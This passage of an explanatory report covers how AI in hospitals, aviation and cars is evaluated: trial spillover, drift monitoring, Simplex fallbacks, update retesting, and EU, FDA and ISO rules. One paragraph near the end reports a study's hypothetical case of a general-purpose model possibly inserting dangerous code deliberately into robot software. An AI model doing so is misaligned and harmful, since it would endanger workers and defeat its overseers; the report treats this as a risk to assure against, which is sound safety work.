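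A hospital deciding whether to introduce the AI needs to know the global effect, which is 3 points here. In a trial that shows the AI in a random half of cases, every doctor gets half the exposure. If half the exposure causes half of each change, their accuracy is 84.5% with the AI and 78.5% without it. The trial would then measure a gain of 6 points, twice what the hospital would get. Spillover can also hide a benefit, as it may have done in Copenhagen.

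Wang and Baiocchi prove that the usual estimate from such a trial is biased whenever more exposure always pushes outcomes in the same direction. They show this in mathematical models of growing overreliance, alert fatigue and gradual learning, so the size of the bias in real hospitals is still unknown. An earlier analysis of the bail trial looked for spillover between cases and found none, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

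### Cluster trials and staged rollouts

Researchers can reduce spillover by randomising larger units. If each doctor either always or never sees the AI, doctors can't carry what they learn from it into their own unassisted cases. Doctors in the same department may still learn from each other, so some trials randomise whole hospitals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends cluster randomisation to reduce spillover. It also recommends monitoring who actually uses AI, because a doctor in the control group could open a chatbot without the researchers knowing.

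Larger units make a trial less precise, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. With *m* patients per doctor and a correlation of *ρ* between their outcomes, a trial needs more patients by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 100 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 6, so 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

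The unit of randomisation also has to match the kind of spillover. EDITH randomises clinic days, so staff don't have to switch procedures between one woman and the next. But every centre runs all three procedures, and if the same experts read mammograms from days with and without the AI, habits they form with it can carry over to the days without it.

In a staged rollout, every hospital eventually gets the AI, but they start at different times. This suits a health service that can't install it everywhere at once. Comparing each hospital before and after it starts is misleading, because other things change too. If new training lowers errors from 10% to 8% everywhere during the rollout, a before-and-after comparison will show a drop of 2 percentage points even if the AI does nothing. Researchers should instead compare hospitals that have started with those still waiting in the same month. They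 should also randomize the order in which hospitals start, because if keen hospitals volunteer to go first, their enthusiasm may explain the difference.

A staged start can separate the AI's immediate effect from habituation, since some doctors are new to the AI in the same month that others have used it for a while. It can't measure lost skill, because nobody stops using the AI. Wang and Baiocchi therefore propose staggering both the start and the end. In their design, some decision-makers always have the AI, others never do, a third group gets it at different times, and a fourth group starts with it and loses it at different times.

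With five periods, this design has ten schedules: using the AI always, never, from one of four starting dates, or until one of four stopping dates. Each schedule needs at least one person, and far more for a reliable result. Dividing people among so many schedules leaves fewer for each comparison, so the estimate of the global effect is less precise. A department with only a dozen doctors may do better to give half of them the AI for the whole trial and accept that it won't learn how their skills change.

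## What has to be checked again once the system is in use?

A trial measures a system with the staff, patients and software present at the time. All of these change after the trial ends, so the results gradually stop describing the system in use.

### Why evaluations expire

A model's error rate can rise even if nobody changes the model. The National Academies use the term distribution shift for a mismatch between the training data and the data a system receives in service. Some shift exists from the first day, because the training data had gaps or came from a simulator. More can develop later, when rare cases become more common. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. If the share of rare cases grows from 2% to 10%, its overall error rate rises from 1.38% to 2.9%. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists other changes that can alter an unmodified model's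 behaviour, including new devices, new coding systems and changes in upstream data.

Users also change. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, describes reduced scrutiny, alert fatigue and possible loss of skill among clinicians who work with AI. Suppliers update their products too, and a scanner update can matter as much as an update to the model that reads its images. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* therefore recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the version in use and reassess a model after changes to its inputs or the surrounding workflow.

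Developers can't test some assumptions before deployment. For example, they can't observe how other drivers will behave around thousands of robotaxis until a city has that many, and they can't confirm a failure rate of one in a million from a few thousand trial runs. Evidence on these points has to come from the system in use.

### A sepsis model during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used brand of hospital records software, estimates each patient's risk of developing it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses the model in an analysis of what happens when it is unclear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI.

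In early 2020, COVID-19 changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts per day rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because so many were spurious, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021).

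The rise in alerts doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost, since many of the new patients really were very ill. Even before the pandemic, the model performed worse than its developer had reported. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 on pre-pandemic Michigan patients, compared with the developer's 0.76 to 0.83. A local test before deployment could have revealed that gap, but detecting the change in 2020 required monitoring the model in use.

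Some models do not decline in performance over time. The systematic review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed at about 0.70 for 19 weeks, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74.

Confirming a decline can take a long time. Suppose a sepsis model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual level of significance, a hospital needs this many confirmed cases from before the change and as many from after it:

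*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

At 30 confirmed cases a month, the hospital will need almost ten months of data after the change. A decline that affects only some patients is even harder to detect. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while it gets worse in one hospital or on one generation of devices. If 5% of examinations use a new endoscope and accuracy on those examinations falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points.

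### What a runtime monitor can check

A runtime monitor is a part that checks, while the system runs, whether a contract's assumptions or guarantees still hold. It can react within seconds, but only to things it can observe. For the runway detector's contract, it could check some clauses and not others:

| Clause | Can a monitor check it during the approach? |
|---|---|
| The output arrives within 0.1 seconds | Yes, from the time stamps |
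| The aircraft is less than 3 kilometres from the runway | Yes, from satellite navigation |
| Visibility is above 5 kilometres | Partly, from an estimate that may be wrong |
| The detector never misses the same vehicle in more than five consecutive images | Only if another sensor shows that a vehicle is there |
| Among boxes with a score near 0.8, between 75% and 85% contain a real object | No, because this takes many labelled images |

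Schuler makes the same distinction in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, a dissertation proposal at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Monitors can check properties such as time stamps and explicit rules directly, but calibration and the match between training and current data need statistical tests or evidence from past use.

The visibility clause is also difficult because, as the National Academies point out, a system may need a learned component to determine whether it is inside its operational domain. A camera-based monitor that has to recognise fog will make mistakes too, perhaps in the same images in which the detector fails.

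### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a fallback, which is the safer behaviour it switches to. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

- An advanced controller performs well but is too complex to verify. Today this is often a learned model.
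- A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
- A decision module lets the advanced controller act as long as the baseline controller could still take over safely, and switches to the baseline controller before that stops being true.

The timing of the switch is essential. In the earlier braking example, the car covers 0.5*v* metres at speed *v* before the brakes respond and *v*²/10 metres while braking. Suppose the decision module checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds. The car travels another 0.1*v* metres before the next check, so if its speed stays the same until then, the module must switch as soon as the distance falls below:

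0.5*v* + *v*²/10 + 0.1*v*

The car needs 31.5 metres to stop at 15 metres per second and 52 metres at 20 metres per second. If the module switched controllers only when the car was 25 metres from an obstacle at the lower speed, even perfect brake control couldn't prevent a collision. Engineers also need a rule for switching back. Without a margin, such as an extra 10 metres, the car could alternate between the two controllers several times a second.

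Simplex makes evaluation easier because the safety proof covers the decision module and the baseline controller and does not depend on how the learned planner behaves. The company can replace the planner without repeating the proof, but it still has to retest driving quality, because a more aggressive planner could trigger a switch to the baseline controller every few minutes.

The proof assumes that the decision module receives the true distance. If the module gets the distance from a learned detector that has missed a pedestrian, it will calculate that the road is clear and leave the planner in control. Simplex therefore protects against bad planning much better than against bad perception, unless the module has its own sensor, such as radar. The baseline controller must also be safe in the situation where it takes over, which Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre was not.

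In medicine, a fallback can consist of giving the software less authority. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Provides information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must authorise in each case |
| A3 | Acts within set limits without authorisation for each case |
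| A4 | Manages care and adapts as it goes |

The paper proposes withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions that support them no longer hold. For example, if laboratory results stop arriving, software that adjusts drug doses at level A3 might drop to A2, so that a doctor has to approve each dose. The paper's examples don't establish that such a scheme is safe. A downgrade also gives doctors extra work without warning, so the hospital needs enough of them available.

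### When most alarms are false

Suppose a system spends 1 minute in 1,000 outside its operational domain. Its monitor raises an alarm in 99% of those minutes, but also in 1% of the minutes inside the domain. Over 100,000 minutes, this gives:

| | Minutes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 100 | 99 |
| Inside the domain | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,098 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. As with the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen, most are false because real cases are so rare.

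The share of alarms that are correct depends on where the system operates. At a foggy airport where 1 minute in 100 lies outside the domain, half of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Engineers can't apply one site's figure to another, and a site's figure will change if its weather or traffic does.

If every alarm triggers the fallback automatically, the system spends 1.1% of its time in fallback when 0.1% would have been enough. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback. If a landing aid switches itself off, the pilot still has the control tower and the view from the window, as before. But a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger, and at this rate it would stop about once every 91 minutes if each alarm caused a separate stop.

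A monitor with 99% accuracy can make a system more dangerous if its fallback is risky enough. Let *H* be the expected harm from one minute outside the domain without a fallback, and *F* the expected harm from one minute in fallback. Per 100,000 minutes, the monitor prevents 99*H* of harm and adds 1,098*F*, so it reduces total harm only if *H* is more than about 11 times *F*.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two checks to agree. If the checks make independent errors, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, the detection rate falls only to 98%, and 91% of alarms are correct. But if the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, because low sun causes errors in both, only about 16% of alarms are correct. Engineers can also match the response to the evidence. A car could slow down slightly after one alarm, which causes little disruption, and stop only if an independent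 sensor confirms the problem.

If alarms go to a person, false ones also affect how that person treats the true ones. Suppose operators act on half of all alarms when 9% are right, and on 90% when about half are right. With these invented response rates, a less sensitive monitor protects the system better:

| | Monitor with more false alarms | Monitor with fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 95% |
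| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Alarms per 100,000 minutes | 1,098 | 195 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 49% |
| Share of alarms operators act on | 50% | 90% |
| Dangerous minutes handled, out of 100 | 49.5 | 85.5 |

If detection mattered most, testing the monitors alone would favour the one in the first column. Developers need to measure how often operators actually respond to the alarms, and measure again after operators have worked with them for some months.

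### Which tests does an update invalidate?

The safest policy is to repeat every test after every change, but a company that updates its software each month can't repeat a two-year trial each time. It has to work out which results still apply. For the landing aid, this might look as follows:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| The developers retrain the detector | Detector tests, tracker tests that use its scores, tests of whether it fails together with a backup | Tests of how pilots respond to the display, if the advice looks and behaves the same |
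| The developers change the tracker's threshold | Tracker tests, misses and false alarms of the whole aid, pilots' response to the new alarm rate | Detector tests |
| The developers redesign the display | Tests with pilots | Detector and tracker tests |
| An airline uses the aid at an airport with different lighting | Every test whose data didn't include that lighting | Tests that don't depend on images, such as timing |

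The last change involves no new software, so a policy that only looks at version numbers would miss it.

Interface contracts offer a way to keep retesting local. If a new detector meets the old contract, and the safety argument for the rest of the system used only that contract, engineers need to retest only the detector. Schuler wants to turn this into a systematic method. The central idea is a "seam contract" for each place where a learned component's output becomes a fact, a constraint or an action for a rule-based component. It has four elements:

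1. A description of the data that cross the boundary, including confidence, time and the version of the model.
2. A numbered set of rules and assumptions about the use of those data, such as how old they may be.
3. A runtime monitor that checks the data against these rules and triggers the fallback.
4. A record of each decision, with the contract version, the checks and the outcome.

Links between contracts would let software calculate a "revalidation frontier", the set of contracts, monitors, tests and components that need another check after a change. If a hospital changed its rule on maximum doses, for instance, the software would follow the links from that rule to everything that relies on it.

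Schuler's research proposal defines the framework and a plan for evaluating it, but Schuler hasn't yet built the tool or produced any results. The evaluation would use a simulated chain from perception to decision and an office assistant based on a language model. In both, Schuler would compare the calculated frontier with one that people had worked out by hand, and count the faults that local retesting misses. For example, if people list five necessary tests and the software selects four of them plus two others, it has found 80% of the necessary tests, and a third of its selection is unnecessary. The missing test matters more than the two unnecessary ones, because without it a dangerous fault could go undetected.

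Schuler also identifies the main weakness of local retesting, which is that a new perception model can produce output in the same format as the old one but make different errors. Local retesting is justified only if the assumptions in the contract still hold, or if the engineers have recorded each change and traced its effects downstream. Changes in the data that leave the format untouched may need much wider tests.

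Results from tests of the whole system are harder to carry over to a new version of the software. The MASAI mammography trial, for example, tested only one version. A contract might guarantee that a new version is at least as sensitive, but the trial result also depended on which examinations got a second reader and how radiologists responded to the software's marks. No contract specified these factors, so the result supports the new version only to the extent that they stay the same.

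### Predetermined change control plans

US regulation of medical devices has a practical version of the same idea. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer specifies future changes to an AI device and asks the regulator to approve them in advance. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan has three parts. For a mammography model, they might contain:

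| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain the model to read images from a new brand of scanner |
| Method for developing, validating and introducing them | Test on 5,000 images from the new scanner, and release the update only if sensitivity is at least 85% there and no lower than before on the old scanners |
| Assessment of their impact | The new images could make the model worse on old ones, so the test covers both |

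If the update passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the predetermined change control plan can still require one. Manufacturers can use these plans in all three main US routes to market. The current rules are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued in August 2025 that followed a December 2024 version.

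Writing the acceptance test before the update exists prevents the manufacturer from lowering the standard after seeing the results. But the plan only protects against problems that the test measures. Suppose a hospital follows MASAI's procedure, in which the top score triggers a second reading, and a retrained model is slightly more sensitive but gives that score to 5% of examinations instead of 8%. The model would pass the test in the table, but 3,000 of every 100,000 women would no longer get a second reading. To catch this, the plan would also have to limit changes in the distribution of scores.

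The rules may loosen further. Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology software, reports that the FDA has invited comments on a petition to replace repeated reviews before updates with continuing oversight for some radiology tools. That oversight would depend on someone checking the tools in use.

### Do hospitals keep checking?

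Many hospitals check their AI little or not at all once it is in use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous way to detect drift. It also reports that 47.4% did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. An earlier survey, described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), found little comprehensive piloting or monitoring of imaging AI in 2022, when about a quarter of hospitals used it.

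In the survey figures, a hospital counts as monitoring even if it checks only one of its tools. This may be why the figures look much better than the claim in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that nobody systematically re-evaluates most clinical AI tools after deployment.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and early testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continued oversight by clinicians. Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. The evidence does not establish this, because a hospital may have a mechanism that the study didn't mention. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of deployments, finding no mechanism in any of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence,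 with up to 22% of deployments having one. Even 22% would be low for a safeguard that many hospitals say they rely on.

There is little evidence yet on which kinds of monitoring work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found that the best evidence on live monitoring came from a small number of studies, mostly in rich countries and weighted towards radiology. In response, the review proposes a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

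The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Slow drift is unlikely to explain many of these early recalls, which suggests that testing before release missed faults. However, the true share of early recalls is probably lower, because the newest devices had not been on the market long enough for the study to count their later recalls.

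## What do safety standards and regulators ask developers to show?

Developers of a landing aid or a diagnostic model have to convince people who did not build it that it is safe enough to use. Laws, standards and regulators' guidance set out the evidence developers should provide. Laws are binding, standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and guidance describes what a regulator expects without creating new legal duties.

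### Which duties are binding, and from when?

The broadest binding law is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in many regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for safety components in products, but the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed them. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

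| Example | How the high-risk duties apply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks emergency calls | Directly, because the AI Act lists this use | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that reads mammograms | Directly, alongside the rules for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| An AI safety component in a factory machine | Through the machinery rules, which the European Commission must amend | 2 August 2028 |
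| A landing aid or a self-driving car | Through aviation or vehicle rules that take the AI Act's requirements into account | When those rules change |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, also gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. That date was already in the original Act as the deadline for public authorities' older systems, so it doesn't mean that an ambulance service can buy a new system in 2029 without these duties.

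Other older systems can avoid the duties for longer. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a product before the start date, it can keep selling that product until it significantly changes the design. In 2030, a hospital could therefore buy software whose maker never had to produce the new evidence. If the maker retrains the model, the exemption may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

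The 2026 amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a robot arm work faster has no safety function, but it still qualifies if a malfunction could make the arm hit a worker. Whether a component meets the second condition depends on the surrounding system, since the same malfunction might be harmless in an arm behind a locked fence.

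### Evidence about the component

An AI system, as the AI Act uses the term, is often only one component of a decision system. Under Article 15, a high-risk AI system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its provider must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, because the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose. A provider could declare 98% average accuracy for a detector that misses a fifth of the objects on the runway, so a buyer also needs to know which errors the metric covers.

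Aviation regulators want more detail. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the EU's aviation safety agency says developers of a learned component should show how they selected and labelled the data, that the data represent the declared operational domain, and that the model performs well on new and disturbed inputs (EASA, 2026). The tests should cover normal, abnormal and rare conditions.

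Developers have to do some of this work before training. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes a framework that gives a learned component its own operational domain. The framework produced a more detailed domain for a collision-avoidance system than earlier attempts had. That system uses neural networks to compress a large set of instructions. The added detail gives testers more specific conditions to cover, but it doesn't show that the component works in them.

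EASA's AI requirements are not yet binding. The agency proposed its first detailed AI specifications in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA also released a draft concept paper in June 2026 on systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Until the new rules take effect, a landing aid has to meet the existing certification rules, which regulators wrote for conventional software and equipment.

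The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, test the model on data independent of the training set, and report results for relevant patient groups as well as overall. Manufacturers can use a different approach if it satisfies the law.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in 2024, sorts AI technologies by how well existing safety methods suit them. In Class I, developers can apply existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify other methods to fill the gaps. In Class III, no known combination of methods is sufficient. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it contains no requirements that a company could claim to meet. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include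 such requirements but was still in draft in 2025.

### Evidence about integration

TR 5469 classifies AI by both its technology class and how the system uses it. Uses range from making automatic decisions in a safety function to having no influence on safety. A small decision tree that can stop a reactor may therefore need more evidence than a large neural network that sorts old maintenance records.

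ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, describes how to derive requirements for a road vehicle's AI from the requirements for the vehicle. In the earlier braking example, engineers would use the distance at which the brakes must receive a report to set requirements for the detector and its training data. They would also have to argue that the finished component meets those requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the established standards ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without any fault. All three are voluntary, although carmakers often require their suppliers to follow such standards.

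To integrate a component, a developer usually needs information that only the supplier has. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This requirement takes effect at the same time as the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

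The agreement could include an interface contract like the one for the runway detector, but the Act does not require one. A supplier might satisfy a weak agreement by providing little more than an average accuracy figure.

The division of responsibility can also change after the sale. If a hospital substantially modifies a high-risk system, or uses another AI system for a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the hospital can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) point out in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* that the boundary between developing a system and using it is often unclear in practice. They assessed a recruitment tool at a large public organisation by mapping every piece of information and every step that used it, from the vendor's software to the employer's final decision. The map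 let them compare the tool's intended use with its actual use, a comparison that separate checklists for the vendor and employer could miss.

### Evidence about the people who use it

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to give deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, instructions they can understand. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, and measures for human oversight. Under Article 14, the design must allow people to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

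These duties don't guarantee that oversight works. Participants in the heart-sound study could overrule the AI, yet they often accepted wrong recommendations. The Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify an experiment to measure it, so a provider may be able to show only that the controls and instructions exist.

The European Union also relaxed a related duty that already applies. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to support that understanding, but not to guarantee any particular level.

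Under US law, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so it needs no FDA authorisation. To qualify, it must let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images, which rules out mammography models. These statutory conditions are binding, but the FDA's guidance on them, which it revised in January 2026, is not.

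The exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the reasons will do so, and that the reasons are accurate. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives reason to doubt the second assumption. It argues that an explanation helps only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and that current methods for explaining AI do not achieve this.

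Adelard also asks whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to recognise wrong information. Companies may introduce AI to work faster or to employ less skilled staff, which can leave people less able to check information when more human checking is needed.

EASA also warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough. It asks developers whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. The developer of a landing aid could answer this by testing pilots in a simulator with late warnings, false alarms and a failed display, but not by using data on the detector.

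### Evidence about the whole system

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires one. The standard, whose third edition came out in 2023, lists topics that the argument must address, but it prescribes no particular technology and sets no maximum accident rate.

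A short safety case for the landing aid might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight and clear weather, aircraft land on an occupied runway less than once in 60 million landings |
| Argument | A vehicle is on the runway in 1 landing out of 100,000, and the tower misses 1 in 100 of these vehicles. The aid warns of 90% of the vehicles that the tower misses, and pilots go around after 95% of warnings |
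| Evidence | Airport records, tests of the aid with vehicles parked on a runway, and simulator trials with pilots |
| Doubt | The tower could see all the vehicles in the tests. Those it misses may also be harder for the camera to detect |

The argument leads to this accident rate:

0.00001 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.0000000145

This is about one in 69 million, so the claim seems to hold. But if the aid warns of only half the vehicles the tower misses, the rate rises to about one in 19 million and the claim fails. The developers then have to test the aid on vehicles controllers have missed, or make a weaker claim. More tests with clearly visible vehicles would not remove the doubt, however well the detector performed.

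Safety engineers call a doubt about a safety argument a defeater. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want developers to keep looking for defeaters until the argument is "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. They place the safety case at the end of a process in which engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse the hazards and derive safety requirements before verifying anything.

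Bloomfield and Rushby consider the early steps the most likely to fail. They say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, and they trace aircraft failures to requirements that did not cover the real hazards. Their main example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. A fault in a single sensor could cause the aircraft's flight control software to push the nose down, and the safety process had not dealt with the likelihood and danger of such a fault.

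Adelard's report explains why the argument for a system with AI usually can't rest on the component. It treats two groups of characteristics separately:

| Component | System |
|---|---|
| How it learns | How much it can do without a person's approval |
| What its requirements say | Whether the rest of the system tolerates its failures |
| Quality and coverage of the data | Which automatic monitors and people can intervene |
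| Test results | How the system and its surroundings change over time |
| Control of versions and updates | Whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |

Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. In all but the simplest applications, engineers can't specify the right behaviour for every input or test enough inputs. Developers still need evidence that the component works, because a system that usually gives wrong answers is of little use even if something else prevents harm.

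The report describes three claims that a nuclear operator could make about a system with an unreliable AI component:

- The system tolerates failures of the AI. For example, the AI may adjust a set of controls only within a range in which every combination is safe.
- The AI could cause a hazard, but a monitor, a conventional safety system or a person prevents it.
- Some risk remains, but the AI prevents greater ones. For example, a robot may occasionally fail but spare workers from exposure to radiation.

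Adelard points out that the first claim, which sounds the strongest, would still hold if a random number generator replaced the AI. British nuclear operators also need to show that using the AI is better than using a conventional alternative, because they have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Different hazards in the same plant may need different claims.

The ALARP principle is unusually relevant to AI because it requires comparing the system with the component to the best practical system without it. The difference is the component's contribution. Declaring accuracy under the AI Act requires no such comparison. Adelard's report is only advice to the regulator, but the duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable is part of British law.

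A safety case can also look convincing without anyone understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that developers under time pressure will let AI write coherent documents that no person has thought through. They propose that the person who approves a system should have to explain the safety argument, predict what would happen in new situations and say what evidence would change the decision. They have designed tests of this understanding but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers.

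### Can a regulator approve a component apart from its use?

If 50 companies install the same detector, it seems wasteful for each to repeat every test. The supplier also knows the training data and the model's earlier failures far better than its customers do. Both are arguments for reusable evidence, and they are strongest for general-purpose AI models, which thousands of companies build into their products.

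Barrett and colleagues tried out such a case with an imaginary robotics company that wants to use a leading AI model to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company needs to argue that the model won't deliberately insert dangerous code. A safety case published by Google DeepMind was a potential starting point. They conclude that customers would benefit from safety cases for general-purpose models as components, but that developers do not currently provide them.

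Bloomfield and Rushby, by contrast, regard safety as a property of a system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are. If a detector misses a fire truck, for example, the hazard is that the aircraft relying on it could hit the truck. They note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Brännström and colleagues warn against the framing trap, a related mistake in which assessors conclude that a whole system complies because one component has passed a test.

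The two positions are closer than they seem. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that software, like the metal in an aircraft part, should meet general quality standards before anyone considers its use. They also ask which general claims about an AI model would be most useful to the companies that build on it. Supporters of reusable evidence don't have to claim that a component is safe everywhere.

Existing practice assesses both the component on its own and its use in a particular system. The FAA can approve the design of a piece of equipment, such as a radio, against a minimum performance standard, but installing it in an aircraft requires a separate approval. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part for cars without knowing which car will use it. The supplier writes down the requirements it assumed, and the carmaker must later check that they match the real vehicle, because the supplier's evidence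 holds only under those assumptions.

There is still disagreement about how much of the evidence for a learned component applies when it is used in a new system. Records of the training data, response times and known weaknesses should usually remain useful. Accuracy has to be measured again if the inputs differ, and the runway study showed that the same confidence scores can be more or less useful depending on the tracker. A regulator could therefore accept the supplier's evidence as a starting point, but should require new evidence about the combined system and its users before approving a particular use.

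That is harder with general-purpose models, because their suppliers don't know all the uses and their customers often can't examine the model. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave the analysis of hazards and requirements to the companies that build each application. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give these companies documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. The robotics company would need much more, including evidence that the model behaves the same way when writing robot code as it did in the supplier's tests.
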